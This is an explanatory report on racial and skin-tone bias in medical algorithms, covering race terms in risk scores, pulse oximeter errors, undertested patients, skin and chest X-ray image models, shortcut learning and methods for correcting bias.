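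A decision about a preventive drug shows what each position would mean for patients. Suppose that 3,000 people in group A have an average risk of illness of 3%, and 1,000 people in group B have an average risk of 7%. The drug gives 19 units of benefit to anyone who would otherwise fall ill and does 1 unit of harm, through side effects, to everyone else. Treatment is worthwhile when

19 × p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 5%,

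where p is the person's risk. Suppose also that the whole difference between the groups comes from one cause, such as untreated high blood pressure, which 20% of group A and 60% of group B have. People with the cause have a risk of 11% and people without it have a risk of 1%.

| Rule | Who gets the drug | Net benefit, group A | Net benefit, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave race out | Nobody, since everyone scores 4% | 0 | 0 |
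| Include race | All of group B | 0 | +400 |
| Leave race out and lower the cut-off to 3.5% | Everybody | −1,200 | +400 |
| Measure the cause | 600 people in each group | +720 | +720 |
| Measure the cause, but miss half the cases in group B | 600 in group A, 300 in group B | +720 | +360 |
| The same incomplete records, with race included | 600 in group A, all of group B | +720 | +400 |

If a model has no information about the cause, leaving race out harms group B. Including race helps, but it is a crude fix that gives the drug to 400 people in group B who don't need it and withholds it from 600 people in group A who do. Khor and colleagues describe this as a conflict between two ideas of fairness, treating clinically similar people alike and giving a disadvantaged group what it needs to reach similar health.

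Adjusting the cut-off is no substitute for better information. The cut-off should depend on the harm of each kind of error, and lowering it to reach group B would give 2,400 people in group A side effects for almost no benefit. Those harms also determine whether race matters, because here race changes the decision only when the cut-off is between 3% and 7%. If the side effects were mild enough to justify a 2% cut-off, everyone would get the drug with or without race in the model, and if they were bad enough to justify 10%, nobody would.

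Measuring the cause is by far the best rule for both groups, which supports the critics. The last two rows partly support Zink and colleagues. When half of group B's cases are missing from the records, people in group B with no recorded cause still have an average risk of 5.3%, so treating them is slightly worthwhile. Adding race to the formula recovers that small gain, but better records would bring a much larger one. Zink and colleagues likewise say that medicine needs to look beyond adjusting for the data it has.

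The example also assumes that the 7% is right. If doctors had missed many illnesses in group B, a model with a race term could wrongly rate its members as low risk, and the people who needed the drug most could be denied it. Zink and colleagues accept that race adjustments may fail when the recorded outcome is biased. A developer who wants to keep a race term therefore needs evidence that this outcome is equally reliable for each group.

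## Unreliable readings and missing tests

A reader can spot a race term in a formula, but errors in a model's training data are much harder to see. A device may give wrong readings more often for people with dark skin, or a doctor may not order the test that would have found an illness. A model trained on the resulting records inherits these errors. Including race can partly correct for poor records, as in the colorectal cancer model, but it cannot show which patients' records are wrong.

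### How a pulse oximeter works

A pulse oximeter is a small clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates how much of the haemoglobin in a patient's arteries is carrying oxygen. Measuring this directly takes a blood sample from an artery. The clip shines red (660 nanometres) and infrared (940 nanometres) light into the finger and measures how much of each passes through. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared light than haemoglobin that doesn't.

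The device has to separate the blood in the arteries from everything else in the finger. Each heartbeat pushes in extra blood, so the light dims slightly with every pulse, while skin and bone absorb about the same amount throughout. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC). It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (AC red / DC red) ÷ (AC infrared / DC infrared)

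A calibration curve converts R into an oxygen saturation percentage. Manufacturers create the curve by lowering the oxygen levels of healthy volunteers and comparing R with the results of their blood tests. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25 × R, so an R of 0.6 gives 95% and an R of 1 gives 85%.

*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, an experiment on live pigs, found that skin pigment affects the reading by weakening the red signal's response to changes in oxygen. In theory, pigment should cancel out in the division, because it dims the pulsing and steady light by the same proportion. When oxygen falls, the red signal should grow and raise R. If it grows less than the calibration curve assumes, R stays too low and the reading stays too high. For example, a true oxygen level of 85% should give an R of 1. If pigment holds R at 0.9, the device shows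 87.5%.

Calibration may add to the error. *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (Ghassemi and Nsoesie, 2022) quotes researchers who had tested oximeters for 20 years, mostly on light-skinned volunteers, and who thought makers had probably calibrated most devices on light-skinned people too. Calibrating on a more varied group should reduce the error for dark skin. But if the same R corresponds to different oxygen levels in different people, a single curve has to compromise between them, as the refitted kidney equation did.

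### How often the device misses low oxygen

In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of them. The records came from patients receiving extra oxygen at the university's hospital from January to July 2020, and from intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. For oximeter readings from 92% to 96%, which would often reassure a doctor, the researchers counted how many of the matching blood tests were below 88%.

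| Records | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and circulation barely changed them. They measure the share of reassuring readings that were false, not the share of patients with low oxygen whom the device missed. In the terms used for risk scores, the device was badly calibrated, because the same reading corresponded to different oxygen levels in different groups.

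The study used race as a stand-in for skin colour, and it included only patients whose doctors had ordered an arterial blood test, so the percentages may not apply to healthier people. Other studies have found the same pattern. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the oximeter missed low oxygen in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of readings from White children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found more missed cases among Black patients on general wards for US veterans. It also found that when one blood test agreed with the oximeter, this was a weaker sign that later readings would be accurate for Black patients than for White patients, so doctors cannot safely rely on a single check of the device.

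In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) prospectively studied 903 patients on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units between 2022 and 2024. They tested five fingertip pulse oximeters that the National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients to use at home. They measured skin tone directly, using a spectrophotometer on each patient's hand, and compared 11,018 oximeter readings with arterial blood tests.

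For the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin. The gap in missed cases of low oxygen was much larger. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices still read above 94% in some cases. Depending on the model, this happened in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin. False alarms were less common with darker skin.

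A small shift in the average can have such a large effect because many patients have oxygen levels near the cut-off. Suppose a device's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The table compares a group for whom the average reading is right with a group for whom it is 1 point too high.

| | Average correct | Average 1 point too high |
|---|---|---|
| True level 92%, device reads above 94% (missed case) | 16% | 31% |
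| True level 95%, device reads 94% or lower (false alarm) | 31% | 16% |
| Root-mean-square error | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared difference between the reading and the blood test. The international standard for oximeters relies on this measure alone. In this example, the error barely changes while the share of missed cases almost doubles. Martin and colleagues likewise found that the measure was insensitive to differences by skin tone.

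Using a different cut-off for people with darker skin would reduce missed cases but cause more false alarms. It probably would not fully solve the problem, because the devices also tended to be worse at distinguishing low from adequate oxygen in darker-skinned patients. The results come from critically ill people, whose poor circulation may worsen the bias, so the gaps could be smaller among people using the devices at home.

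Earlier prospective studies of pulse oximeters had conflicting results. Martin and colleagues cite a study of 394 intensive care patients that found a larger error with darker skin and another of 400 hospital patients that found no effect, but both judged skin tone subjectively. The back of the hand may also differ in colour from the fingertip, where the oximeter's light passes through, so *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* measured skin colour on both the back of the hand and the palm side of the finger.

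Some pulse oximeters may be less biased. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (Barker and Wilson, 2022) tested a Masimo sensor on 75 healthy volunteers as their oxygen saturation was lowered from 100% to 70%. The sensor's average error was −0.20 percentage points for Black volunteers and −0.05 for White ones. Both researchers were Masimo executives, and healthy volunteers are easier to measure than critically ill patients. Still, Masimo says it calibrated the sensor on nearly equal numbers of dark- and light-skinned people, so the result suggests better design can shrink the bias.

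### What the US regulator asks of makers

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration recommended, but did not require, that makers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reports a Johns Hopkins analysis that searched the public summaries of cleared devices for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any of the terms, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Some makers may have run such tests without mentioning them, but a hospital could not tell that from the summary.

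In January 2025 the agency published stricter draft recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). They call for at least 150 participants, whereas the international standard calls for 10 and does not address skin tone. Makers would assess skin tone with both a colour chart and an instrument. The FDA also wants a prominent label on new devices shown to perform comparably across skin tones. As of April 2026 the document was still a draft, and even a final version would not be binding.

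The proposed test may also be too lenient. According to Martin and colleagues, a device could pass even if its average error differed by 1.5 points across a wide range of skin tones, about the largest difference they found. In the example above, a difference of that size would raise the share of missed cases from 16% to 40%.

Manufacturers are meanwhile releasing new products. Medtronic has received clearance for a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones, according to 3BL Media's *Medtronic receives FDA clearance for Nellcor™ pulse*. Pennic's *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (July 2026) reported a root-mean-square error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a new Philips sensor. That figure alone does not show whether the sensor misses low oxygen equally often in every group.

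### From a false reading to a false score

Suppose a patient's true oxygen level is 91% and the oximeter shows 95%. The English home-monitoring scheme told patients to seek medical help at 94% or lower and go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. This patient should go to an emergency department but would get no warning.

The same error can mislead staff on a hospital ward. UK hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2), which gives points for abnormal vital signs and calls for an urgent review at a total of 5. On its standard scale, an oxygen level of 91% scores 3 points and 95% scores 1. If a patient's true level is 91% but the reading is 95%, and the patient is breathing 22 times a minute, which scores 2, the total will be 3 instead of 5. The patient may then not get an urgent review, even though the points are added correctly and race is not used in the score.

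Treatment thresholds have the same weakness. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, warns that a hospital may discharge a Black patient whose reading is 92% but whose oxygen is actually low. Doctors also use a reading below 88% as one of the criteria for prescribing home oxygen to people with chronic lung disease.

A machine-learning model can inherit the error in two ways. If the oximeter reading is an input, a reading of 95% indicates more danger in a Black patient than in a White one, and a model that treats the two readings alike will underestimate the Black patient's risk. If the reading defines the label, for example "oxygen fell below 90%", missed episodes are recorded as normal, and the model learns to predict the oximeter's reading. Testing the model on more oximeter readings would not reveal the problem, because they would contain the same errors.

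Ghassemi and Nsoesie argue more generally that models trained on data from biased devices will repeat or worsen the bias. This is very plausible, but they do not measure the size of the effect for oximeters. The harm to patients is also hard to quantify. The review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found fairly consistently worse outcomes among patients whose low oxygen the device missed. Some evidence suggests that Black patients in this group get poorer treatment than the others, but there are too few comparable studies for a firm conclusion.

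### When the untested count as healthy

An oximeter reading can be checked, but often there is no measurement because nobody ordered the test. Developers training a model to predict an illness such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, often take the labels from laboratory results and record everyone without a result as healthy.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 White patients and 100 of 1,000 Black patients are ill, but doctors test 80 of the ill White patients and 60 of the ill Black patients.

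| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 100 | 100 |
| Ill and tested | 80 | 60 |
| Ill but recorded as healthy | 20 | 40 |
| Recorded rate of illness | 8% | 6% |

A model that fits these records perfectly predicts a risk for the Black group that is a quarter lower than the White group's, although the two groups are equally ill. If the tests are accurate, the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of ill patients who get tested (10% × 0.6 = 6%). A calibration check would not detect the error, because the predicted and recorded rates are both 6%.

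Using the model might then make undertesting worse. If a hospital tested only patients whose predicted risk was above 7%, the average White patient would be tested and the average Black patient would not. Fewer tests would produce fewer recorded cases, and the next version of the model would rate the Black group's risk even lower. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) warn of this feedback loop in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*.

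Disparate censorship, in which doctors test one group more often than another, differs from undertesting, in which they test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. Disparate censorship may be reasonable if the group tested more often is at higher risk.

Undertesting does not always make a model less accurate for one group than for another. If the model in the example did not use race and the groups were identical on every input, it would rate everyone at 7%, which is equally too low for both groups. In practice the groups' inputs usually differ, so the model can learn the difference in testing even without data on race.

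Chang and colleagues simulated two groups with different levels of risk. When doctors undertested the higher-risk group, the gap in the model's accuracy between the groups grew as doctors missed more cases. When they undertested the lower-risk group, the gap stayed very small, because that group had few cases to miss.

The model's errors also depend on which cases doctors miss. If doctors miss only the mildest cases in each group, the sickest patients still have the most recorded illness, so the model can rank patients correctly even if its percentages are too low. If the illness causes different symptoms in one group and doctors test only for the usual ones, the ranking becomes less accurate too.

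### Measuring the missing tests

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, studied emergency visits at hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor, Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a blood count. Much of that gap arose because the White patients were older and nurses had rated their cases as more urgent. The researchers therefore paired visits by Black and White patients with the same age, sex, main complaint and urgency rating.

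| Test, Boston, matched visits | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The results in Michigan were similar. Black patients got fewer blood counts, metabolic panels and blood cultures but more troponin tests, so the bias probably depends on the illness. These gaps are far smaller than the one in the worked example. They were also measured across all patients, not just the ill, and a missed test does much less harm to a healthy person. Nobody can tell from these records how many illnesses doctors missed, because untested patients have no results.

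*The Label Is Not the Disease* avoided this problem because UK Biobank tested participants' blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor had ordered a test. Records had missed 19% of the people with blood sugar in the diabetes range, 32% of those with low kidney function and 62% of those with anaemia. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer of these missed people than models trained on the blood measurements did.

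Records did not always understate illness more in non-white participants. Among people whose anaemia had gone unrecorded, the share diagnosed within five years was 14 percentage points higher for non-white than for white participants. A developer who assumed that records always miss more illness in minority groups could therefore adjust an anaemia model in the wrong direction.

Most of these people had the same measurement repeated by their own doctor in later years, so missing tests were only part of the problem. After a first abnormal result for anaemia, only 38% had a diagnosis or iron prescription on record within a year. Some doctors may have judged a borderline result not worth recording.

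### Correcting the records

The simplest correction is to train only on patients who had the test, but this discards data and may not work for the people doctors usually don't test. Another is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble those rarely tested, but this works only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctor's decision to test.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose estimating illness in the untested:

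1. Train a model of illness on the tested patients only.
2. Train another model to predict who gets tested, using race as well as the medical inputs.
3. Keep the results of the tested patients, and give each untested patient the illness model's estimate instead of "healthy".
4. Retrain the illness model on these labels. Its estimates, multiplied by each patient's chance of being tested, should also agree with the original records.
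5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

Step 4 lowers the estimates most for untested patients who resemble those doctors usually test. This counteracts the bias in the records that makes frequently tested groups look sicker.

The researchers checked the method on 5,301 intensive care patients, about 90% of whom had been tested for infection. They treated these patients' records as the truth about who was ill, then hid some of the results to simulate biased testing. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the corrected model ranked the one with sepsis higher 62.0% of the time, close to the 63.3% of a model trained on the full records. Three of the eight alternative methods had a smaller gap between Black and White patients than the corrected model, but one of those three ranked patients worse than chance.

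Real doctors may miss cases in ways the simulation did not include. The method also cannot learn about types of patients whom doctors never test.

*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) models the hidden progress of kidney disease and treats test results as occasional observations of it. Patients with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a urine test in a six-month period as patients without it. For patients without diabetes, the correction brought the ratio of observed to predicted cases from 1.55 to 1.01, where 1 is ideal. The paper compared people with and without diabetes, so it is unclear how well the method would correct a racial gap.

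### Why more of the same data doesn't help

If the hospital in the worked example collected ten times as many records, they would still show illness rates of 8% and 6%. Random error would shrink, so the model's estimates would be more precise but still wrong. Adding records only from Black patients, a common remedy when a group is under-represented, would leave their recorded rate at 6%. A million more oximeter readings would not reveal the device's error without blood tests to compare them with.

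A measurement that does not depend on a doctor's decision to test helps. If the hospital tested 1,000 Black patients chosen at random, about 100 would be ill. The estimated rate would probably fall between 8% and 12%, which is enough to show that 6% is too low.

A sample may also be enough to train a model. *The Label Is Not the Disease* used blood measurements from a random 10% of the training participants. A model trained directly on these measurements found about as many cases of diabetes and low kidney function as a model that used them to correct the full records, and it found more cases of anaemia. But UK Biobank participants are healthier and less deprived than the general population, so a hospital would do better to sample its own patients.

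## Skin and X-ray image models

More data can still help when a model was trained on too few patients from some group, and skin images are the clearest case. Researchers usually sort these images by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). The scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight, so it is a rough measure of colour and an even rougher one of race.

### How few training images show dark skin

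*Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 open collections with 106,950 images. Only 2,436 of the images had a recorded skin type, and of those, ten showed type V skin and one showed type VI. Most of the other images probably show pale skin too, since 11 of the 14 collections with a stated origin came entirely from Europe, North America or Oceania, and none came from Africa.

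*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 public collections containing more than 1.1 million images. An estimated 5.8% of the images show type V or VI skin, compared with 43.8% of patients at dermatology visits worldwide. A model inferred nearly all the skin types, so the 5.8% is approximate.

The newest collections have done little to change this. The range of diseases pictured on pale skin is still growing, but still almost none are pictured on dark skin. Some collections also overlap heavily, which undermines external validation, the testing of a model on patients from places or periods not used to build it. A developer who tests on a second collection may unknowingly be using images much like those in the first.

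### Three skin cancer models on darker skin

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested three models that separate skin cancers from harmless growths. They collected 656 photographs from Stanford clinics, all with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Of these, 208 showed light skin (types I and II) and 207 showed dark skin (types V and VI).

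The table shows how often each model rated the cancer as higher risk when shown one cancer and one harmless growth. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Original test | Stanford images | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, retrained | Dark skin, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 93–94% | 65% | 64% | 55% | Not retrained | Not retrained |
| DeepDerm | 88% | 56% | 61% | 50% | 72% | 74% |
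| HAM 10000 | 92% | 67% | 72% | 57% | 74% | 77% |

DeepDerm, ModelDerm and HAM 10000 all did much worse than in their original tests, and worse on dark skin than on light skin. On dark skin, DeepDerm did no better than guessing. At the cut-offs set during development, DeepDerm caught 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin, while ModelDerm caught 41% on light skin and 12% on dark skin. HAM 10000 classified almost every image as harmless.

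Skin colour does not explain the whole gap. The researchers matched the two groups to have about the same number of cancers, but the types differed. Of the 48 cancers on dark skin, 32 were uncommon types, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. When the researchers left out uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared (68% on light skin and 70% on dark), but DeepDerm still had a gap of 9 points and HAM 10000 a gap of 13. That comparison included only 16 cancers on dark skin, so its figures are uncertain.

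Three dermatologists who judged the same photographs showed a similar pattern. Their combined score was 75% on light skin and 62% on dark skin, but about 80% on both when uncommon diseases were excluded. This difference also matters for training, because many skin models learn from labels that dermatologists assigned by looking at a photograph.

The researchers then retrained DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on 60% of the Stanford images and tested them on held-back images. Retraining closed the performance gap between light and dark skin, but neither model came near its original score. Part of the shortfall is probably due to the test images, which showed only growths that a doctor had found suspicious enough to biopsy. The retraining and test images also came from the same clinics, so the improvement might not carry over to other places. The team could not retrain ModelDerm because its developers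 let outsiders submit images but not alter the model.

These models date from 2020 or earlier. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* reports an average gap of 7 points across studies on the same kind of score.

### Was accuracy for Black patients half what developers claimed?

Norori and colleagues write that skin models trained mostly on White patients have about half the accuracy their creators claimed when tested on Black patients. Their source, *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda* (Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues, 2023), reports a test of a single app on 123 photographs of type VI skin from a Ugandan telehealth company. The app included the correct diagnosis among its five suggestions for 21 of them, or 17%. Its maker had reported 69.9%, so the accuracy was about a quarter of the claimed figure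 rather than half.

The test is weak evidence about skin colour, however. It had no light-skinned patients from the same service for comparison, and general practitioners made the reference diagnoses from the photographs. The diseases also differed from those the app knew best. Fungal infections made up 33 of the 123 cases, and the app recognised none of them. Without those cases its accuracy would still have been only 23%, so they explain a small part of the drop. The Stanford study is better evidence of a racial gap, although its figures are less dramatic.

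*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that unfamiliar diseases are a large part of the problem. The study compared a model trained on skin cancer images with more general models, scoring each by its average accuracy across disease categories. The cancer model scored 62% on the kinds of growths it had trained on and 21% on a collection dominated by other conditions, such as rashes and infections. Random guessing among that collection's seven categories would score 14%.

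On the Stanford images, each model scored 10 to 18 points higher on its best skin tone than on its worst. No skin tone was consistently the worst, and the cancer model did worst on the lightest skin. The researchers conclude that the change in diseases matters more than skin tone.

That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. The two comparisons used different tasks, and each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. Chance alone would also produce some gap between the best and worst groups, because that difference is never negative. But the study gives good reason to doubt that more photographs of cancer on dark skin would be enough for a clinic that mostly treats eczema and fungal infections.

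The study's two vision-language models, which had learned from skin images paired with text, did better on unfamiliar diseases. They scored 34% and 36%, and about 40% after training on only ten labelled examples per category. A clinic could label that many images itself, but the model would still be wrong more often than right.

### Which patients X-ray models wrongly called healthy

Chest X-ray collections are much larger than skin image collections and include many Black patients. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections containing 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They measured how often the models gave the label "no finding" to patients who did have a disease. If a hospital used a model to decide whose X-ray a doctor reads first, these patients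 would go to the back of the queue.

In the only collection that recorded race, the model wrongly labeled Black and Hispanic patients as healthy more often than White patients. It also made this error more often for women, people under 20 and people insured through Medicaid. The error was often more common still among patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the model missed disease in Hispanic women more often than in White women.

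The model wrongly labelled patients in some groups as healthy more often than other patients, and wrongly labelled them as ill less often. This suggests that it leaned towards "healthy" for these groups, since lower accuracy alone should have made both kinds of error more common.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study cannot show what caused the gap, partly because the groups differed in case mix. In one of the collections, 21% of Black women under 40 had no finding, compared with 15% of White women under 40 and 7% of White women over 40. When a model applies one cut-off to groups that differ this much, its error rates will differ too, even if it reads every X-ray in the same way.

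They also question the labels, which software produced by reading radiologists' reports. On "no finding", the software agreed only moderately well with radiologists who labelled the images directly. The radiologists who wrote the reports may also have missed more disease in some groups, as happens when doctors undertest those groups. The researchers split each collection at random into training and test images, so both parts would contain the same kinds of mistakes. A model could therefore look accurate by repeating those mistakes, and it would be marked wrong when it spotted disease the radiologists had missed.

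The case-mix objection fits the results better. If radiologists had missed disease in Black patients, a fair model would have appeared to raise too many false alarms for them, but the study found fewer. A higher share of healthy people in a group would shift both error rates in the direction the study observed. Bernhardt and colleagues did not estimate how much of the gap case mix explains or suggest that the models were fair.

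Newer kinds of model have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, used the collection that recorded race to test a model trained on X-rays and text. The model missed disease especially often in some combined groups, such as Black women. Age also made a large difference, with a gap of about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The objections about case mix and labels apply here too. A first version of the study appeared in February 2024, so it does not cover the most recent models.

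### How a model learns a shortcut

Some gaps arise because a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) describes a model trained on photographs from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The cancer clinic often put a ruler beside a growth to track its size.

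Suppose each clinic supplies 1,000 photographs. The cancer clinic has 400 cancers and puts a ruler in 90% of its pictures, while the general clinic has 50 cancers and uses a ruler in 10%. Neither clinic uses the ruler more for cancers than for other growths. The shortcut then develops in steps:

1. Of the 1,000 photographs with a ruler, 365 show cancer. Of the 1,000 without one, only 85 do.
2. The model makes fewer errors in training if it raises the risk whenever it sees a ruler, so it learns to do that.
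3. The developers test it on other photographs from the same two clinics. The ruler still predicts cancer there, so the model scores well.
4. A patient at home photographs a growth with a phone and no ruler. The model rates the risk too low.
5. If people who cannot easily see a specialist are more likely to be Black, the missed cancers will fall more heavily on Black patients, although the model knows nothing about race.

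The newspaper also reports that one model had learned to associate doctors' pen marks on the skin with cancer, and produced 40% more false alarms on images with such marks. In the Stanford study, fewer of the images of dark skin had marks or rulers, but the researchers concluded that this did not explain the models' worse results on dark skin.

### Race as a possible shortcut

In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that image models can learn to identify a patient's self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, which doctors cannot do by looking. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, a review that discusses an early version of the work, notes that the models also performed well on images from outside the training data. Differences in age or tissue density did not explain the result. The models detected signs of race in every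 region of the image, and could still identify race when the researchers degraded the images so badly that experts could not recognise them as medical images.

This shows that an image model can still detect race when its developers leave race out of the inputs. Doctors cannot check for this by looking at the images, because they do not know what the model is picking up.

Gichoya and colleagues found that models could learn to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, but could not identify the cause. Anything that differs on average between people who report different races could help the models, including ancestry, living conditions and the equipment at their hospital, so the finding is not evidence that race is a biological category. It also does not show that a model trained to find pneumonia uses race to do so, because a model may contain information that has no effect on its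 answer.

However, a model that can recognise race can fit racially biased labels better by using it. If doctors have undertested Black patients, for example, an image model could match the records more closely by rating Black patients' risk lower.

In 2024, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that models use demographic shortcuts when they classify disease. They studied chest X-rays from six collections, as well as skin and eye images. Models that encoded more information about patients' demographics tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups.

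### Balanced data, separate cut-offs and removing race signals

The most direct correction is to balance the data by adding images of the underrepresented group or showing the model the existing ones more often. This worked for the skin models in the Stanford study, but it can't correct wrong labels, and suitable images may not exist. Some researchers use artificial images to make up the shortage. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, cites evidence that generated skin images can be unreliable for diagnosis and that image generators can underrepresent dark skin.

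Using a separate cut-off for each group changes the score at which the model flags patients in that group, without changing the model itself. One problem, according to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, is that patients belong to many groups at once. The categories of sex, age, race and insurance in their study would produce 180 combinations, many with too few patients to set a reliable cut-off. Another problem is that self-reported race is inconsistent.

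Separate cut-offs may also fail to equalise both missed illnesses and false alarms. Suppose that, at the same rate of false alarms, a model catches 90% of illnesses in White patients and 80% in Black patients. Lowering the cut-off for Black patients would catch more of their illnesses but also cause more false alarms. A hospital could instead ignore a random one in nine alerts for White patients. Sensitivity would then be 80% in both groups, but the model's users would miss twice as many ill White patients and help no more Black patients.

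The main complaint about equalising error rates is that it can make a model worse. In 2022, Haoran Zhang and colleagues compared methods for making chest X-ray models fairer and found that those that equalised performance across groups did so by lowering it for every group. Methods meant to help the worst-served group did no better than simply balancing the data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that it is ethical to worsen a model for one group to achieve equality. That doubt is hard to dismiss in medicine, because patients need an accurate diagnosis more than they need the same error rate as other patients.

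In the third correction, developers try to remove the race signal from the model. In one version, they train a second model to guess the patient's race from the features the first model extracts from the image. They penalise the first model whenever the second guesses correctly, so the first gradually learns features that reveal less about race. Daneshjou and colleagues tried a related method on DeepDerm, but they used it to hide which collection an image came from rather than the patient's skin tone, and the performance gap between light and dark skin remained.

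Yang and colleagues found that such corrections can work well on patients like those in the training data but often fail elsewhere. Models that were both accurate and fair where they were trained were often no longer the fairest at new sites. For example, a hospital might have an old X-ray machine, which makes disease harder to see, on a ward with many Black patients. Lowering the cut-off for Black patients would compensate for the machine there, but it would add false alarms at a hospital where everyone is scanned on the same machine.

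The models that stayed fairest at new sites were often those that encoded the least information about patients' demographics. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest choosing models on that basis instead of picking the one with the smallest fairness gap in the original data. This advice is useful to developers who have no data from the hospitals that will use the model, but the pattern is only a tendency across many models, so a model chosen this way may still be unfair.

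A newer method seems to narrow the gap between patient subgroups without losing accuracy. According to Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026), it trains a model to be similarly certain about patients in different subgroups, and needs no demographic data once the model is in use. On skin images, the gap in sensitivity between subgroups fell from 50 to 26 percentage points while overall accuracy rose. In a test for the eye disease glaucoma, the gap fell from 41 to 31 points and accuracy rose slightly.

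The remaining gaps are large. The skin images came from the HAM10000 collection, which is not one of the three for which Wen and colleagues found skin type information. The skin result therefore probably concerns age and sex, and is not evidence that the method helps patients with dark skin.

### Looking for shortcuts before training

All of these corrections start from a model that already exists. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have instead built a tool, G-AUDIT, that examines a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. The name stands for Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing, which also describes the idea. For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's sex or the year of the image, the tool considers two things:

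- Utility is how much the attribute helps to predict the label.
- Detectability is how easily a model could work out the attribute from the image or text.

An attribute is a likely shortcut if it predicts the diagnosis and is easy to detect in the image. The ruler in the earlier example meets both conditions. A patient's postcode might also predict cancer, but a model could not use it if nothing in the photograph revealed it.

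The Jerusalem Post reports that the researchers tried the tool on a set of images and a set of health record texts. The image attributes with the highest risk were height, width and year of collection. The researchers used the texts to study stigmatising language by doctors, and for several tasks the doctor's specialty carried a higher risk than the patient's sex or race. An audit that compared results only by race and sex would have missed these attributes.

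A high risk does not prove that a model will use the shortcut, so developers still need to test the finished model. The tool also depends on which attributes the dataset's creators recorded. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of reviews, found that only 3 of 35 public skin datasets labelled skin tone, which is one argument for documentation standards. An audit of the recorded attributes in the other 32 could find a problem with image size or year but could not check for one with dark skin.

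## Language models that give medical advice

A written case often states the patient's race in its first line, so a language model doesn't have to infer it as an image model does. Hospitals are building language models into tools for writing notes, sorting emergency patients and supporting treatment decisions. Patients also consult them directly, often with no doctor to catch a mistake.

### How discarded formulas get into the answers

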